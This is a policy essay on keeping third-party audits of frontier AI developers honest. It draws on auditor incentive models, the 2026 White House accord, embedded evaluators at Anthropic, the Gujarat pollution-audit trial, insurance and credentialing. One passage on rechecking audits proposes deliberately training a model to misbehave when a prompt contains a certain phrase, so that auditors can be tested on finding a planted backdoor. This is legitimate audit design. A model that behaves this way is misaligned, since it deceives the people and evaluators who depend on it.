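In the model, AI companies race to release new technology. A company that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a disaster. Each company has an auditor and can see how good that auditor is before deciding whether to take precautions. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example and then slows it down, while a careless auditor never catches one.

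Careful auditing costs more, so a careful auditor makes a profit of −1 and a careless one makes 0. The model's most important case is a company that behaves safely when its auditor is careful and cuts corners when its auditor is careless. With a payment of 1.2, the auditors' profits are as follows:

| What the government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
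| 1.2 to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, withdrawn if the auditor missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat subsidy makes both kinds of auditor richer, but being careless still pays better by exactly 1, so nobody improves.

A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails to reward careful auditors, although it looks more efficient because the government pays only for results. A careful auditor's clients behave safely, so the auditor has nobody to catch and collects nothing, however large the bounty is. Careless auditors have plenty of unsafe clients but don't notice them. Bova et al. simulated a market in which auditors and companies gradually copy their more successful peers. With a bounty, the market settled into careless auditing and unsafe companies, much as it would have with no payment.

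The last option works better because it pays auditors for preventing unsafe behaviour. A careful auditor keeps the money while its clients stay safe, and a careless one loses the money when the government discovers what the auditor missed. The payment must exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 here. If careless auditors caught unsafe companies half the time, they would sometimes keep the money, so the minimum payment under the model's formula would rise to 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33.

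Even this payment doesn't keep every auditor careful. When companies behave safely whatever their auditors do, a careless auditor has no unsafe behaviour to miss and keeps the whole payment. Some auditors then become careless, some companies notice, and unsafe behaviour returns for a while. A much larger payment would keep more auditors careful, but those auditors would also slow down companies whose technology carries little risk.

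Two of the model's assumptions limit its relevance to frontier AI. It assumes 50 AI companies, and the payments helped less when Bova et al. reduced that number to about ten. It also assumes that every company must have an auditor, so it shows how to keep auditing honest in a compulsory market but not how to create a voluntary one.

Withdrawing the payment also requires the government to find out what the auditor missed. Suppose it finds out only one time in five, an assumption that goes beyond the published model. A careless auditor then expects to keep 80% of the payment, so the payment has to exceed 5, rather than 1, before careful work pays better. For rare catastrophes, the government might not find out for decades. It would need its own testers to repeat some audits, which is a good reason to have the British institute even if the number of private auditors grows.

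If a government rated auditors by how many violations they found, it would repeat the mistake of paying bounties for violations, because an auditor whose clients had all improved would look useless. Ordinary bug bounties, in which a company pays researchers to report flaws in its software, are different because the company chooses to offer them and usually isn't punished for the flaws they report. Research grants like Britain's also avoid some of the problem, since officials can try out a new tool before paying for more of it.

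### Customers and insurers who can refuse

A government can require its own suppliers to be audited without regulating anyone else. The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme worked this way, and over 1,100 people became certified assessors. Procurement rules can therefore increase demand for audits directly, and the supply of auditors soon afterwards.

The same approach could work for AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A developer would probably spend $1 million on an audit to keep a contract of that size. But the government would need to be willing to lose the supplier, and the supplier might decide it could manage without the government's business. Anthropic went on releasing frontier models after the Pentagon blacklisted it in March 2026. A purchasing rule would also tend to cover only the products an agency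 buys, not a developer's unreleased models.

Insurers have similar power over companies that need cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims about generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer uses this wording has to go without cover for those claims or buy a separate policy, and the seller of that policy can ask for evidence that the AI works properly.

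The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, is trying to do for AI agents roughly what fire insurers did for electrical goods. It developed a standard, AIUC-1, that covers areas including security, reliability and the handling of private data, and it offers insurance linked to certification. According to Desai, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants have announced a joint service that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' report on security controls. An accountant examines a company's controls, and the AIUC-1 part includes quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents.

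The pairing should help both supply and demand. Many business customers already ask for a SOC 2 report, so AIUC doesn't have to persuade each of them to care about an unfamiliar certificate. Accountants get a new service to sell to existing clients. Quarterly tests are also better than an annual certificate, although a developer can change a model many times in three months.

Because insurers pay claims, they have good reason to want accurate tests for common failures, such as an agent giving customers the wrong refund. But insurance, like the legal advantage Connecticut offers certified companies, does little for catastrophic risks. Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, also warns that better methods don't guarantee a credible result if the assessor lacks expertise or independence.

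### Six companies promise to hire an auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light, one-page pact.

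Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to monitor safety, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to consider what the auditors report. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of them. In July 2023, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that promised the Biden White House outside testing of their models before release. Yet even basic audits were still rare in January 2026.

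The accord leaves the auditor's job unclear. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Rugaber and colleagues say auditors will check whether the company's controls work. The first task could require testing models, while an accountant might be able to do the second by reading records. Desai complains that the accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore design a company's controls and then approve them.

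Another professional auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from cheaper competitors who don't. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules, but the market-for-lemons model predicts the same problem when companies can keep the same promise by buying very different audits.

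The White House has at least started to set dates. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. In early December it published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
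- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards for the controls it is supposed to check. This could be useful if the auditor tells the developer that its draft standards are too vague to audit. But the standards are internal, so each developer will write its own, as Meta did when it defined "timely" for EY's audit of Facebook. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

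A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. But the White House has other ways to put pressure on developers, as it showed with export controls in June, so the companies may not feel entirely free to ignore the accord. Outsiders can also easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the date the government announced, though it is harder for them to check whether the audit was thorough.

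The accord adds to demand, because six wealthy companies have said they will become customers. But six customers wouldn't keep the laboratory described earlier in business, and it would be unwise to invest based on a promise that a company can drop next year. The accord is more useful to existing firms, which could gain a year of practice before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028.

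### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei had made a more specific offer on 12 September, when he invited outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic so that they could publicly confirm whether a company was slowing down in developing more capable models.

The company acted on this six days later, when it announced that Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Even part of that would be far more than Britain's £11 million fund. The investment could greatly increase the supply of evaluators, which the accord does little to address.

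Accenture's independence is open to question. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. Accenture earns money when businesses adopt AI, so a report that made Claude look dangerous could cost it sales, though it is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio is also working as an evaluator and that the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares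 in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be allowed to see, or how they should report their findings. If each developer decides these questions for itself, readers will struggle to compare evaluators' reports on different companies.

The first results show how much redaction matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred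 and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Chiodo told Krywko in September that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This is too pessimistic, because METR published a finding awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

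Edwards made a better prediction when she told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. Anthropic's reason for the redactions serves its business as well as its stated wish to slow the race. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant. Other experts might interpret that evidence differently if they could see it.

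## How can compulsory audits be kept from becoming a formality?

Compulsory audits are less likely to become a formality if the company under audit can't choose or pay its auditor, and if someone else repeats part of the auditor's work. The best evidence comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where reforms like these cut false reports by about 80%. Repeating an auditor's work would be harder for AI, because a second tester can't check most claims about a model as easily as a reading from a chimney.

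### Why a guaranteed client may want a worse audit

A company that buys an audit voluntarily usually wants to convince someone, such as a customer. If audits become so lax that customers ignore them, the company stops buying them. A mandate removes this check, because the company needs a report every year whether or not anyone believes it. The company therefore has reason to choose the auditor who charges least and asks the fewest awkward questions, and auditors who want the work have reason to compete on price and leniency.

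Illinois and California ban audit fees that depend on the result, but this only partly helps, because the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average. Some auditors will accept that loss, but they will tend to lose clients to more lenient auditors.

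A regulator could instead punish auditors for leniency. If it reviews one audit in 20 and always recognises a lenient one, the penalty must exceed $10 million to outweigh the $500,000 the auditor gains by being lenient, and a small firm doesn't have $10 million. If it reviews one audit in five, the penalty only has to exceed $2.5 million. If the developer can't replace its auditor, the auditor gains nothing by being lenient, so even a small penalty should work.

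Licensing the auditors doesn't solve this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Part of the case for such schemes, which the scholar Gillian Hadfield developed under the name "regulatory markets", is that competition would push private assessors to keep their standards up to date. But AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) points out that developers would typically select and pay their assessors. The assessors would therefore compete to offer what developers want, which may not be a rigorous audit.

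### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to pay for an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the factory's emissions and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules look strict. Each audit team needs four people with relevant degrees, the board must recertify the team every two years, and a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

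Everyone involved nevertheless thought the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether better incentives would help. With the board's cooperation, they studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010, and randomly chose about half to follow new rules:

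1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats more closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

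Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors had put 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. A made-up figure just under the limit is easy to produce and unlikely to attract attention.

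| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees, from the factory | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new ones. The reform therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

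The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than at factories under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

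The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The board warned of closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the board was willing to act on them.

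Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. The board adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that auditors' fees are now also set in advance. The trial lasted only two years, so it can't show whether auditors would eventually learn to collude with the people who recheck their work.

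The trial also can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They think each reform depends on the others. Auditors could accept a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked. Rechecks would do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. The accuracy bonus probably had some effect of its own, since auditors began reporting noticeably more pollution when it started.

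### Can anyone recheck an AI audit?

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because two people can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect roughly the same pollution reading. A model's refusal rate can be rechecked in a similar way, since a second team can send the model the same biology requests, provided the developer has kept the version the auditor tested.

A finding that a model couldn't help an expert build a weapon is much harder to recheck. If a second team disagrees, it might be more skilled, have used more computing power, or be too easily alarmed. A bonus like Gujarat's could even do harm here, because it would pay auditors for agreeing with the rechecker. The simplest way for both to agree is to use the same standard test, even a weak one.

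Planting flaws for auditors to find could also keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI developer and a public tester could together train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, or slip a failed test into a large set of records. An auditor who found the planted flaw could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to plant.

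Much of an AI audit concerns simpler facts. A second auditor can check whether the developer ran the promised tests before release and whether the published scores match the logs. These rechecks should work almost as well as they did in Gujarat, and would make it risky for an auditor to accept a company's paperwork without verifying it.

Frontier AI is also a much smaller market. With six developers, rechecking 20% of the audits would mean about one a year, and the other five audits would not be rechecked. Repeating a fifth of the work in every audit would be better. The penalties also differ. Gujarat's board could have a factory's electricity cut off, while Illinois can only seek fines that are small for a large developer.

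### Paying from a common pool

Tech Policy Press' funding plan would apply part of the Gujarat reform to AI. An independent non-profit would select the assessors and pay them from a fund, so that no developer pays its own. Philanthropists could contribute, but the industry could easily afford the $6 million or more a year that six level 2 audits would cost.

The fund's managers would need to know what each assessor is good at. Assigning auditors at random makes sense when all of them can measure soot, but for AI developers it could send a team of biologists to examine network security. The fund could instead choose at random from the assessors qualified for each task, though some tasks may have only one or two. It could also assign assessors for several years at a time, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated clients because an auditor needs time to learn how such a client works.

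The main objection is that the fund would be the only buyer. If its managers had poor judgement, every developer would get a poor audit, and an assessor the managers disliked would have no other client. Developers would also have to show their secrets to people they hadn't chosen. It would be reasonable to let them reject an assessor for a stated reason, such as an investment in a competitor, as long as they couldn't keep rejecting people until they got a friendly one.

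Under a common pool, developers can still influence assessors by means other than fees. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI seeking significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to accept such control.

Evaluators have tried to set limits themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control and openness about methods, findings and access. It would rule out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared, and Accenture would struggle to meet the condition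 on other business because it helps companies adopt Claude. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not ordinary fees from the developer.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the Forum's members aren't very independent. Many grew with money from effective altruism, and people move between them and the AI companies. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard. The standard's check on evaluators' employment doesn't cover recent jobs at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers, and no such standard can stop an evaluator from worrying about future access.

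The missing employment checks would be easy to add. Protecting future access requires a law, because an evaluator can publish a harsh report without risking its access to the next model only if it has a legal right to examine that model. Donations may do less damage than fees. A donor who worries about AI might prefer an alarming report, but that bias would at least run in the opposite direction from the developer's.

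### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created to oversee American auditors after the Enron fraud. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards, which should give it some legitimacy, but it could work at the speed of a private organisation. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

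The American accounting board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress didn't adopt compulsory rotation, although three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of it. Two decades of inspection hadn't made careful work routine by 2023, when the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions. Inspectors pick many of those audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower.

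A board that checks AI audits would need to see everything the auditor saw. Illinois wouldn't currently allow this, since even the state gets only a redacted report. The board would also have to recruit scarce specialists. Listed companies and brokers pay for the accounting board through a levy, and AI developers could fund this one the same way. A board of 30 people at $250,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, more than the six audits it would check. Giving the job to an existing public testing body would probably make more sense until there are more audits to oversee.

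The most serious objection is that an overseer can confirm that an auditor followed a good procedure only if somebody knows what a good procedure is. Without that knowledge, inspectors would mostly check whether the auditor had filled in its working papers, and the oversight would become a formality too. The overseer would still catch auditors who invent results or skip their tests, which was most of the problem in Gujarat.

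### Standards that keep changing

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing fixed auditing standards for AI is "actively harmful" because the standards multiply, contradict each other and quickly go out of date. The paper's example is ChatGPT, which within a year gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and produce images. A safety standard written for the original product would have missed most of these changes.

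A model can also become more dangerous without changing. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which chained together several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that a model that only produced text couldn't do this. Similarly, a model that writes harmless code today might become a biological risk once it can use better design tools.

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that updates audit methods as the technology changes. Auditors would examine the whole process of building and running a model, including its training data and the company's attitude to safety. In aviation, for example, assessors ask employees how seriously their company takes safety. The board would also consult people affected by AI, whom technical committees rarely include.

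Whoever pays for a permanent board may gain influence over it. If developers pay, they could press for standards they already meet. If taxpayers pay, a legislature can cut the budget, and California's lawmakers removed a standing commission from SB 813 before the commission began work. A board would also need authority over auditors, or it would add another standard to the ones it was meant to replace.

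Developers can't prepare for criteria that might change in the middle of an audit, and frequent changes would force small auditors to keep retraining. The board could publish a new version every six months and apply each version only to audits that begin afterwards. The criteria could then be up to six months behind, but the board would still update them far faster than ISO updates its standards.

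Auditing a developer's process may make the audit more likely to become a formality. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors who could have tested a platform often checked its documents instead, and a developer's account of its safety culture is even easier to make look good than a list of procedures. It would help if auditors held interviews that the company didn't arrange and checked what happened the last time an employee objected to a release.

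A board would also have to decide which harms an audit should cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' practices much.

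These warnings help in judging a mandate before anyone hires an auditor, because even a fully independent auditor can be told to check the wrong things. Illinois addresses catastrophic risks but not everyday ones, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice. Where a certificate helps a company in court, as in Connecticut, a weak audit could leave an injured person worse off than no audit.

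### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

An AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers hire IVOs. The developer would pay the premium, but the insurer would pay for any harm the developer's models caused, so the insurer would want to know how dangerous those models were.

Suppose an insurance policy pays out up to $1 billion, and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount. It would charge about $10 million a year plus its costs. If the true chance is 3%, it should charge about $30 million plus costs, so it is losing $20 million a year on average. It would gladly spend $1 million on an audit strict enough to reveal this, and would have no reason to want a lenient one.

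The Institute for Law and AI describes insurers as private regulators who reduce risks to make premiums more affordable and limit their own losses. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training and devices that record how people drive. An AI insurer could charge less to developers with better safeguards, and would have a reason to keep checking those safeguards after selling the policy.

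For this to work, courts must hold developers liable for the harm, and insurers must have enough money to pay. Otherwise a poorly funded insurer could undercut its competitors, collect premiums for years without examining developers closely, and go bankrupt after a disaster. The law would therefore have to set minimum cover and capital.

Insurance would work much less well for the largest disasters. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy stops at $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year, so it has little reason to pay for a serious investigation. The victims or the government would bear nearly all the loss.

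Insurers may not want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Mosaic, another insurer, said people in the industry see the technology as too much of a "black box". Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, thinks the government would have to intervene to build a healthy market. If no insurer offered cover, requiring it would amount to a ban on frontier AI, and lawmakers would probably postpone the requirement.

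Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the federal government already makes insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and could do the same for severe AI risks. This would be sensible and inexpensive, and if one insurer's estimate were a hundred times another's, it would show that the prices were guesses. But in terrorism insurance, the government has agreed since 2002 to cover much of the cost of a very large attack. A similar promise for AI would bring in insurers but weaken their reason to investigate, because taxpayers would bear more of the loss.

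Another possibility is for the developers to insure each other. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a company that they would own jointly, which would set safety standards, review incidents and fund research. Each developer would lose money if another was careless, so it would have a reason to object. Its experts would also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer's. But all the members would save money if they agreed on low standards, and each might hesitate to show an incident to its competitors. (Dattani has worked for the insurance start-up AIUC, and according to Bak-Coleman also sits on METR's board.)

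Compulsory insurance can't replace auditors, because insurers would still need people who can test models. But it would give auditors a client who wants accurate answers, at least about harms that are common enough to price and small enough to insure.

### How hard should it be to become an auditor?

Strict entry requirements keep out incompetent auditors but slow the growth of a profession that is already too small. Such requirements delayed Europe's medical-device rules and the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme by years.

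The Gujarat trial is somewhat reassuring about looser rules. Auditors there had the required degrees and certificates, yet many filed false reports. The trial kept those requirements but changed the auditors' incentives, and most of the false reports disappeared. Incentives therefore seem to matter more than credentials, at least for honesty. More auditors also volunteered than the trial needed, probably because it paid well. But any trained technician can measure soot, while few people know how to find a dangerous ability in a new model, and better incentives won't quickly give more people that skill.

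Tech Policy Press' article on credentialing points out that the organisations that train and certify AI auditors compete with each other, as auditors do. A quicker, cheaper course attracts more students, so training standards may fall along with auditing standards. The article recommends a legal minimum for training. It also suggests that lawmakers could require an assessment without specifying its content, which would leave companies some flexibility. Without rechecks or an overseer, such an assessment seems likely to become a formality.

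Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise of several accreditation tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties. A new firm could qualify within months to check a developer's records, and only later to judge the developer's biology tests. This would let accounting firms and academics start soon on work they can already do. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop held by its AI Office, also covers qualifications and independence.

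Independence rules can be stricter when fewer companies need an audit. On the earlier assumptions, each audit takes four person-years, so six developers need 24 of the 300 that the field can supply. If waiting periods and bans on shareholding excluded half the specialists, the audits would still take only 16% of the remaining specialists' time. If the law covered 100 companies, the audits would take 400 person-years, more than the whole field can supply, and such strict rules would be impossible to keep. A government that starts with the few largest developers can therefore set strict independence rules from the beginning, and extend the mandate to more companies as it trains more auditors.
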